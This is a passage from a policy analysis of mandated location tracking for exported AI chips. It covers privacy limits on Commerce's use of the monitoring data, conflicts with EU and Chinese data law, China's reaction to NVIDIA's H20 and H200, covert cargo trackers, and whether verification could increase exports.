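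Whether the "untested" objection holds also depends on the mechanism. Companies have long carried out site audits and signed statements about their stock, and the March version allowed both. The objection is fairer when applied to a worldwide network of landmark servers.

The official cost estimate does not show that tracking is cheap. CBO expects Commerce to need the equivalent of ten more full-time employees at an average of $240,000 a year, or $12 million in total through 2031. It also expects the mandate that unlicensed companies supply information to cost less than $214 million a year, the threshold in the law on such mandates. The second figure leaves out the security mechanisms themselves, because exporters already need a licence for these chips and new licence conditions do not count as mandates under that law.

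Companies that sell chip tracking have the opposite interest from chipmakers, because a mandate would bring them customers who are required to buy. Their assurances deserve as much scepticism as the Association's doubts. Commerce could learn more from a public trial in which independent testers secretly moved some of the chips, then published how many of those the system detected and how many honest owners it wrongly flagged.

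### When the customer is the problem

The Commerce Department's remote-access rule of 16 November 2026 is an interim final rule, which an agency puts into effect without first publishing a proposal and can revise after hearing comments.

Such a rule puts most of the work on cloud operators, because neither a ping nor an attestation identifies the customer. To decide whether a rental needs a licence, an operator would in practice have to find out who the customer is, where its parent company is headquartered, and whether it will resell access. The operator may also need to know how much computing the customer wants.

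An earlier Commerce proposal, from January 2024, would have made American cloud companies collect foreign customers' names, addresses, sources of payment, email addresses, telephone numbers and internet addresses. A shell company can supply all of these, so a serious check also has to establish who owns the company.

The defence bill would also oblige Commerce to require licences for remote access, McGuire told Shepardson and Freifeld. This would make the policy more durable, because a later administration can withdraw a rule by itself but needs Congress to remove a statutory duty.

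Customer records are more sensitive than the data from a ping, and most of them concern people who have done nothing wrong. A hospital in Kuala Lumpur that rents a few GPUs does not need to be in an American government database. The operator could keep its identity checks on file, submit licence applications where the rule requires them, and otherwise hand over records only on specific written request. An auditor could test a sample of the checks on site to confirm that the operator carries them out.

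### What officials may do with the data

Both the 2025 and June 2026 texts require Commerce to prioritize confidentiality, but only when it develops the stronger controls that may come later. No equivalent duty covers the first mechanism, which would start producing data years earlier. The June text requires Commerce to consult privacy experts, among others, and use their advice to align the first mechanism with "best practices in security, privacy, and export compliance", but it lets Commerce judge which practices are best.

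Older laws fill part of the gap. The June text applies section 1761(h) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which shields licence applications, investigation evidence and some other information from public requests under the Freedom of Information Act. The commerce secretary can still release this information in the national interest. A routine monthly location report may not clearly fit any of the protected categories, so a careful drafter would mention monitoring data by name. The Freedom of Information Act separately exempts confidential business information, and the Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal officials to disclose companies' secrets without legal authority.

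These laws mainly restrict who outside the government can see the data, and do much less to restrict what officials do with it. Section 1761(h) requires officials to share relevant information with other agencies that enforce export controls, and lets congressional committees ask for it. Nothing in the June text would stop an official from using the register to prepare for trade talks with Malaysia, or an intelligence agency from using it to choose targets. Owners who fear that kind of use need an explicit limit on the purposes for which officials may use the data.

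Owners would also struggle to challenge a decision. The June text applies section 1762 of the same 2018 law, which exempts export-control decisions from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, including the usual right to court review of an agency's actions. A company could still bring a constitutional claim, but a foreign company operating abroad may have no constitutional rights to rely on. The June text does require Commerce to publish draft rules and consult the public, so owners could comment before the system starts, but this requirement would not give them a way to respond if Commerce later accused them wrongly.

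### When two countries' laws conflict

An operator in Frankfurt or Shanghai must obey local law as well as its American licence. American courts can generally order a company to hand over records it controls, wherever they are stored, and the CLOUD Act of 2018 confirms this for cloud providers. Storing telemetry in Europe therefore offers little protection against an American order if NVIDIA runs the service.

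European law, by contrast, limits foreign governments' access to data. Under Article 48 of the General Data Protection Regulation, a foreign court order or administrative decision does not by itself justify sending personal data out of the European Union, unless an international agreement supports it. An individual customer's name is personal data, and an internet address can be, but a GPU's temperature is not. The EU's Data Act also requires cloud providers to take steps to prevent foreign governments from obtaining non-personal data held in the Union where access would conflict with European or national law.

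China's Data Security Law forbids organisations in China from giving data stored there to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without official approval. This could affect lawful sales as well as smuggling, because the United States now considers export licences for some advanced chips to China case by case. A Chinese buyer might accept a monthly check as a condition of the licence and then need the Chinese government's permission to answer it.

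The June text partly addresses the problem. Commerce's draft rules must explain how the mandate would work in countries with data privacy laws or data localisation laws (which require companies to keep certain data inside the country). The rules must also offer flexibility where those laws require it. The text does not guarantee an exemption or specify which country's rules an operator should follow if it cannot comply with both.

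The simplest way to avoid a conflict is to export less data. A signed ping reply contains no customer names, and a relay can hide the machines' addresses. If an audit requires more data, a local auditor could read the records inside the country and send BIS only the conclusion. For personal data held in Europe, an agreement between the two governments would be safer than a clause in a sales contract, because a contract cannot exempt a company from its own country's law.

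### Clauses to look for

An assessor can judge most mandates by eight clauses. The table compares the June 2026 text with wording that would protect owners while still letting BIS investigate smuggling.

| Clause | June 2026 text | Better wording |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Detect illegal diversion; no stated limit on use of the register | Officials may use the data only to investigate diversion |
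| Recipients | Commerce, and other agencies through existing law | A closed list of agencies, with a record of each transfer |
| Retention | No limit | Keep signed answers for five years and telemetry for 30 days, unless an open case needs them |
| Security standard | Priority for reducing risk, in later controls only | A named standard from the start, and a report of any breach within 72 hours |
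| Audit | Reports to Congress on how well the mechanisms work | A yearly outside check of who looked at the data and why |
| Notice | None for the owner | Tell the owner about a failed check within two days, and about other uses unless a judge allows a delay |
| Remedy | Time to repair a mechanism before reporting; no appeal | A chance to answer before any penalty, an independent appeal, and compensation for wrongful penalties |
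| Expiry | None, though Commerce can waive requirements in narrow circumstances | The mandate ends after five years unless Congress renews it |

The purpose clause should come first because the others depend on it. If every use of a record is lawful, an auditor cannot tell whether an official misused it. The retention periods in the table are open to argument, and investigators might reasonably want to keep signed answers for longer, but if a mandate sets no period, an owner has no limit to enforce.

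Even a law with all eight clauses would mainly bind officials. NVIDIA could still use a customer's telemetry for its own business, unless its contract or another law prevented it. An operator should therefore ask for a contract that keeps monitoring data away from the supplier's sales staff and cloud business. It should also require the supplier to tell the operator about any government demand for its data, where the law allows, and to challenge demands that go beyond the mandate.

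Updates need their own clause, because a contract that requires the operator to install every new version lets the supplier change what the software monitors. A safer contract lists the data fields and commands the software may use, requires 60 days' notice of any addition, and lets the operator refuse the addition without losing security fixes. It should also forbid the supplier from disabling or slowing the chips remotely, and set damages for each hour of lost computing, since an operator would otherwise have to prove its losses after its customers had left.

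Customers who rent GPUs need protection as well. A bank that rents them in Johor, for example, has no contract with NVIDIA and no export licence, so it can enforce limits on monitoring only if its rental agreement with the operator contains them.

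## Judging how buyers and suppliers will react

A mandate can strictly limit what officials learn and still fail if buyers turn away from the chips. Transformer describes a scenario in which foreign governments come to see tracked chips as dubious, their companies buy from Huawei instead, and Washington loses the global reliance on American AI infrastructure that it wanted to cement. Huang told senators that the United States is best served when the world's AI infrastructure "is built on American technology".

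Monitoring will reduce sales only if buyers dislike it enough to give up the chips and have another supplier. Sales can also fall because of export restrictions, competition or a government's instructions. These causes are hard to separate from the effect of monitoring in the best-known case, the dispute over NVIDIA's H20.

### What happened to the H20

NVIDIA designed the H20 for China, with performance low enough to satisfy American export rules. In April 2025 Washington began requiring a licence for it anyway, which stopped sales. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May. In mid-July NVIDIA said the government would grant the licences, and later that month the White House called on officials in its AI Action Plan to explore location verification for advanced chips.

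On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned NVIDIA to explain the risk of backdoors in the H20 chip and submit supporting documents. Its public notice cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions in exported chips, and a claim by unnamed American AI experts that the technology for tracking NVIDIA's chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. Neither shows that the H20 contained such a function, and the notice did not describe any test of the chip, suspicious message or piece of code.

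The American debate that the regulator referred to was real, however. Petrie told Transformer that NVIDIA's processors already contain the encryption key needed for location tracking, according to the company's own documentation. Supporters of a mandate cite this to show that the check would be easy to introduce. A suspicious buyer could take it to mean that the chip is ready to be tracked.

NVIDIA denied the allegation at once. On 5 August its chief security officer, David Reber, published the statement against backdoors, kill switches and spyware. He assured China that NVIDIA's chips had no such functions and urged Washington not to require them. But he gave outsiders no way to check the denial, such as firmware they could rebuild from source code.

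Chinese officials then discouraged purchases. On 10 August a social media account linked to state television called the H20 unsafe, but also complained that it was neither advanced nor environmentally friendly. Two days later, Bloomberg reported that the authorities had urged companies to avoid the chip, particularly for government and national security work. According to the Financial Times, Chinese leaders had also taken offence when the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said he wanted Chinese developers to get "addicted" to American technology.

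NVIDIA reported about $4.6 billion in H20 sales in the quarter ending April 2025, none to customers in China in the following quarter, and about $50 million in the quarter after that. The American licence requirement explains most of the initial collapse. Sales did not recover after the Chinese campaign, and NVIDIA's finance chief attributed this to geopolitical issues and stronger competition in China. These figures don't measure the effect of monitoring, because nobody had required it for the H20.

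### The H200 in late 2026

The more powerful H200 is a better test of how far China's suspicion extends. The Trump administration allowed its sale to approved Chinese customers in late 2025, after trade negotiations. According to House committee records cited in *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026), the Commerce Department cleared the sale of 879,000 NVIDIA and AMD chips to Chinese buyers in the six months to May 2026.

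The main obstacle was now on the Chinese side. According to *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters report in AsiaOne, about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong in early November. In July, officials had reportedly told Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and others that they could get permission to buy limited quantities for training but should prefer Chinese chips for inference. Total approvals might come to fewer than 200,000 chips, less than a quarter of the number Washington had approved, although the American figure includes AMD chips and licences that may never lead to a sale.

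ByteDance and Tencent received their first deliveries in August under case-by-case import licences. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that each company had American permission for up to 100,000 chips but had to keep most of them outside the mainland. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China* adds that Hong Kong, where most of the chips had to stay, could not supply enough electricity to run them. By November, several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 chips.

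Chinese companies evidently still want the hardware. AsiaOne reports that by the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500s, a weaker NVIDIA graphics card that complies with the export rules. Their combined list price was over $35 billion, or nearly $12,000 per card.

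Companies would be unlikely to order this many NVIDIA chips if they expected the chips to compromise their security. They may still see a risk but think they can contain it by isolating the machines, or they may be more afraid of falling behind competitors. The high prices don't show that buyers are indifferent to monitoring, because they also reflect scarcity.

### China's response to the tracking requirement

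NVIDIA's November 2026 tracking requirement for foreign neoclouds, some of which rent chips to Chinese companies, gave China a more concrete reason to object than the H20 had, but the reaction in China has been mild so far. Caixin's *英伟达要求新云公司追踪芯片位置* (2026) presented the requirement as NVIDIA did, as a precaution against smuggling. The Chinese technology site 快科技's *英伟达出手！强制海外客户部署GPU定位工具* (2026) said that Fleet Intelligence could not currently be considered a GPS locator inside the GPU or a remote shutdown system.

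The Chinese government's public comments have been less informative. On 3 December a reporter asked the foreign ministry about Huang's closed hearing in Congress. CCTV News' *外交部：中方对于美国对华出口芯片管制的立场是一贯的* (2026) reports that the spokeswoman, Mao Ning, said she was not familiar with the details but that China's position on American chip controls was consistent; she did not mention tracking.

Two weeks earlier, China had reacted much more strongly to the American rule on remote access. *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the commerce ministry promised countermeasures if Washington enforced the rule. The threat came days before a summit between Xi Jinping and Donald Trump. The stronger reaction suggests that losing access to computing worries Beijing more than having American software monitor the chips. But the tracking requirement is only days old,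 and China may still object to it.

### Fear, bargaining and industrial policy

A sincere fear of backdoors would explain why Chinese officials singled out government and national security work when they discouraged H20 purchases. Such a fear would be rational, since the United States could order an American company to change its firmware and has a strong interest in Chinese AI. But the fear fits less well with the decision to let leading internet companies train models on the H200, which exposes some of China's most valuable commercial secrets to NVIDIA's hardware.

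In November reporters asked Mao about reports that Northwestern Polytechnical University, which carries out defence research, had bought several H200s. She said she was unaware of the case and criticised the United States for "unjustifiably suppressing Chinese institutions", according to Global Times' *China opposes US overstretching national security concept, unjustified suppression of Chinese institutions* (2026). If Beijing believed that the H200 had a backdoor, it would especially want to keep the chip out of a defence university, but the reports don't show that the government approved the purchase.

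Bargaining would explain some of the timing. The regulator summoned NVIDIA soon after Washington agreed to allow H20 sales again, and the commerce ministry made its threat just before the summit. But if Beijing had used its security complaint only to get better chips, it should have welcomed the H200. Instead, it kept most H200s out even after Washington approved them.

Support for domestic chipmakers explains that decision better. In November 2025 Reuters reported that China had told new state-funded data centres to use only Chinese AI chips, which excludes every foreign supplier, not just NVIDIA. Preferring Chinese chips for inference also gives domestic companies a market where they can compete, while AI developers keep some access to NVIDIA's chips for training. Transformer mentions reported plans to triple China's AI chip production in a year.

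Even this division of work is ambiguous, because a government that fears a kill switch would have reason to choose it too. A shutdown would immediately interrupt a service with millions of users, whereas a developer could resume a training run from its last checkpoint on other chips.

Beijing can also sincerely fear dependence on US suppliers without believing that their chips contain a backdoor. In April 2025 Washington stopped H20 sales by requiring a licence. Better monitoring can't protect a buyer from losing future deliveries, spare parts or software support.

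Industrial policy and fear of dependence seem to explain most of the limits on the H200. Fear of hidden functions probably matters more for government systems, and bargaining may have affected when officials spoke up.

| What China might do | Explanation it would support |
|---|---|
| Relax limits after its engineers inspect the firmware, without a trade concession | Fear of backdoors |
| Ban NVIDIA's chips from sensitive sites but allow unlimited commercial use | Fear of backdoors |
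| Relax limits soon after a tariff cut, with no change to the chips | Bargaining |
| Tighten limits as Chinese factories produce more comparable chips | Support for domestic chipmakers |
| Apply the same limits to chips from a country it trusts | Support for domestic chipmakers |

The first observation would be the most useful because NVIDIA could help bring it about. The company could offer Chinese reviewers an open monitoring component with reproducible firmware and ask what else they would need before approving purchases. If the regulator kept refusing to name a test that the chip could pass, its security argument would look weaker. But if it only rejected this particular inspection, that would prove little, because a kill switch could be elsewhere in the GPU.

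Another test is to compare how Beijing treats different NVIDIA products. If it freely admitted millions of RTX Pro 5500 cards while still blocking the H200, distrust of NVIDIA as the company that signs the firmware could not explain the difference. Officials would need to point to a risk specific to the H200 or to how companies use it.

### Trackers in the cargo

On 13 August 2025, a week after NVIDIA's statement, Reuters reported that American authorities had secretly put location trackers in some shipments of advanced chips. The shipments included Dell and Super Micro servers with NVIDIA and AMD chips. Agents usually hid the devices in the packaging, but one source described a 2024 case in which some were inside the servers.

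These trackers can help investigators follow a suspicious shipment through several resellers and build a case against those responsible. They target particular shipments, and a buyer who finds one can remove it. They are far less dangerous than a hidden function in a GPU, which could stay there for years and might be able to read data or stop the machine.

The trackers still undermine assurances about open monitoring. When an official tells a Malaysian operator that a location check reports only one signed number, the operator has to believe that the government has no secret arrangement besides the public one, and the trackers show that it sometimes does. They also mean that NVIDIA's denial could be completely true and still not reassure a buyer of NVIDIA-based servers, because NVIDIA does not control everything that happens to a server after the chip leaves the factory.

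How much should a buyer's suspicion increase? Suppose a buyer thinks there is a 5 percent chance that the United States would secretly alter chips. The buyer also believes that a government willing to do that would have a 90 percent chance of hiding trackers in cargo, while one unwilling to alter chips would have a 30 percent chance. After the report, the buyer's estimate should be

0.05 × 0.9 / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.3) ≈ 14 percent

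With these invented numbers, the suspicion nearly triples, but the government is still much more likely to leave the chips alone. Someone who thinks any government would track suspicious cargo should hardly change their mind.

Some evidence suggests that revelations about covert access can affect sales. In November 2013, five months after the first reports based on Snowden's documents, the American network company Cisco reported that its orders from China had fallen 18 percent. A Cisco executive said the revelations had made customers stop and rethink their purchases, but denied that the effect was material. Orders from several other emerging markets also fell, so distrust can't explain the whole drop in China.

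A government could keep covert trackers for real investigations and still reduce the damage by requiring a judge's approval for each tracker, forbidding agents to alter chips or firmware, and publishing the number of shipments affected each year. When it announces an open mandate, it should also say that covert tracking of cargo may continue. Buyers would not like this, but they would feel less deceived if they found a tracker.

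### Buyers outside China

Buyers in the Gulf have accepted close supervision in return for chips. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Humain of Saudi Arabia to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 NVIDIA GB300 chips each, provided they met strict security and reporting requirements. Both companies wanted the chips enough to agree, but this does not show that they trusted Washington. The approvals are also weak evidence of how buyers with less money or political support would react.

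Southeast Asian governments have had to protect a growing industry while showing Washington that they take smuggling seriously. In July 2025, Malaysia introduced its own permit requirement for exports and transshipments of advanced American AI chips. Two months earlier, a deputy minister had announced a national AI system based on Huawei's chips, but her office withdrew the statement a day later. Malaysia evidently saw some value in a second supplier but considered it politically risky to advertise one.

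These efforts did not prevent the American rule of November 2026. ChinaTechNews.com's *US moves to block China’s remote access to AI chips* (2026) reports that BIS named Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil as countries with an "unacceptable risk of diversion". Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any of them.

For cloud operators in Southeast Asia, losing Chinese customers is a more immediate worry than surveillance. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reports that NVIDIA told some partners to provide at least 51 percent of their services to customers outside China, and also describes a surge in black-market prices. *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026) quotes one reaction: "It will definitely hurt business." Operators would have this problem even if their chips reported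 nothing, so Fleet Intelligence would not explain all of any later fall in Southeast Asian sales.

American companies also do business in the Asia-Pacific region. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) gives the example of International Computer Concepts, an NVIDIA partner from Illinois that opened its Asia-Pacific hub in Malaysia in 2026. A company that has just invested in the region is more likely to install the Fleet Intelligence tool than to leave, at least while no comparable supplier exists.

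European governments have worried openly about dependence on American technology. In early 2025, politicians and commentators in several countries asked whether Washington could disable the F-35 fighters it had sold them. The Pentagon denied that the aircraft had a kill switch, but their operators rely on American software updates and spare parts. Yet in a joint statement that August, the European Union said it intended to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips and planned to adopt security requirements in line with American ones. These were intentions rather than sales, but they do not suggest that Europe was about to abandon the chips over a location check.

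Published sales figures for all three regions do not separate orders lost to monitoring from those lost to licensing delays, shortages or price. Rental prices might be more informative. If customers dislike monitoring, GPUs enrolled in Fleet Intelligence should rent for less than otherwise identical GPUs that are not enrolled. Researchers could compare the two while the requirement is taking effect, before nearly every neocloud has enrolled.

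### Western suspicion of Chinese equipment

Western governments have often restricted Chinese equipment without publicly proving that it contained a backdoor. In 2012 the US House Intelligence Committee concluded that Huawei and the telecoms company ZTE could not be trusted to be free of Chinese state influence. Its public report relied heavily on the companies' ownership, their links to the government and their incomplete answers. China's regulator reasoned similarly when it treated American politicians' plans as grounds to suspect NVIDIA's chips.

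Several later cases involve the remote control that chip buyers fear.

| Equipment | Evidence made public | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H20 | American proposals and unnamed experts' remarks | Whether the chip has any hidden function |
| Huawei network equipment in Britain | Years of published reports on poor security engineering | Whether any flaw was deliberate |
| Chinese solar inverters | A May 2025 Reuters report of undocumented radios in some devices | How many devices, which makers and what purpose |
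| Deye solar inverters | A remote shutdown of devices in the United States and elsewhere in November 2024 | Whether China's government could order the same |
| Yutong electric buses in Norway | A 2025 test by the transport operator Ruter, which found remote access for updates and diagnostics | Whether anyone would misuse it |

A solar inverter converts a panel's output into the kind of current the grid uses, so an attacker who switched off many at once could destabilise the supply. The Deye shutdown arose from a commercial dispute over where the company's inverters could be sold and used. It is the only case in the table where someone publicly used remote control, and the reason was closer to export control than to espionage. The Norwegian test is also strong evidence, but only of a capability. Ruter concluded that the manufacturer could in theory stop a bus, but did not conclude that it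 had ever tried.

Both sides therefore see enough reason to restrict a product if it could be misused and a rival government has power over its supplier, even without proof of misuse. That can be sensible for a power grid, where waiting for proof of an attack would be reckless. But either side is inconsistent if it demands such proof before discussing its own products. An American official who would exclude Chinese inverters because they can be updated remotely cannot fairly dismiss every worry about updates to an American GPU.

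China and Western countries differ more in the quality of their evidence than in how readily they suspect foreign hardware. Britain published years of findings on Huawei's code, including some in the company's favour, while China has released no comparable examination of the H20. Western evidence is not always better, though. The Reuters report on inverters relied on anonymous sources and did not identify any manufacturer.

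Lithuania chose a narrower remedy in November 2024, when its parliament voted to block remote Chinese access to the management systems of solar, wind and battery installations above 100 kilowatts. Owners could keep the equipment if they cut off that access. A foreign data centre could treat American GPUs similarly by routing the supplier's management traffic through its own server and letting out only the agreed reports.

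### Can verification increase exports?

Supporters of monitoring argue that it could increase sales, because officials who can check where chips are may approve exports they would otherwise consider too risky. The Gulf licences are the best evidence for this. Microsoft also said in November 2025 that it had received licences for the UAE covering the equivalent of 60,400 older A100 chips, and credited updated safeguards. If such safeguards were decisive in the approvals for G42 and Humain, suppliers would have to lose sales of about 70,000 comparable chips elsewhere through distrust of monitoring to cancel out the gain.

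Outsiders cannot tell whether the safeguards were decisive, because both Gulf governments had also promised large investments in the United States and lobbied at the highest level. The conditions covered the companies' security and reporting more broadly, so the approvals do not show what effect a location ping alone would have.

Washington approved 879,000 chips for China before any law required exported chips to verify their location, which is evidence against the idea that verification is necessary for approval. Most of the obstacles to delivery then came from Beijing. The new licence requirement for Southeast Asia also casts doubt on the idea that verification is enough to avoid restrictions, because NVIDIA had offered location software for almost a year when BIS imposed it. But the software was optional, so this did not test how officials would treat a fully monitored fleet.

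Political priorities can matter more than the technology. In 2025 Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment told Transformer that location verification makes sense only if Washington wants to restrict China's access to chips, and he doubted that it would want to for much longer. The November 2026 rule shows that it still does, at least for computing that Chinese companies rent abroad. If a later administration lifted the restrictions, verified chips would have no licensing advantage, but their owners would still bear the cost of monitoring.

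Regulators could test the commercial argument by committing in writing to a specific benefit for monitored operators. For example, BIS could promise a licensing decision within 30 days to any operator whose chips had passed every check for a year, and publish how many licences it granted to monitored and unmonitored sites. It would have to compare operators with similar customers and locations, because the most trustworthy ones may be the first to enrol. Until such figures exist, a chipmaker cannot reliably promise buyers that monitoring will get them more chips, and a buyer should ask for that promise in the licence before accepting the software.
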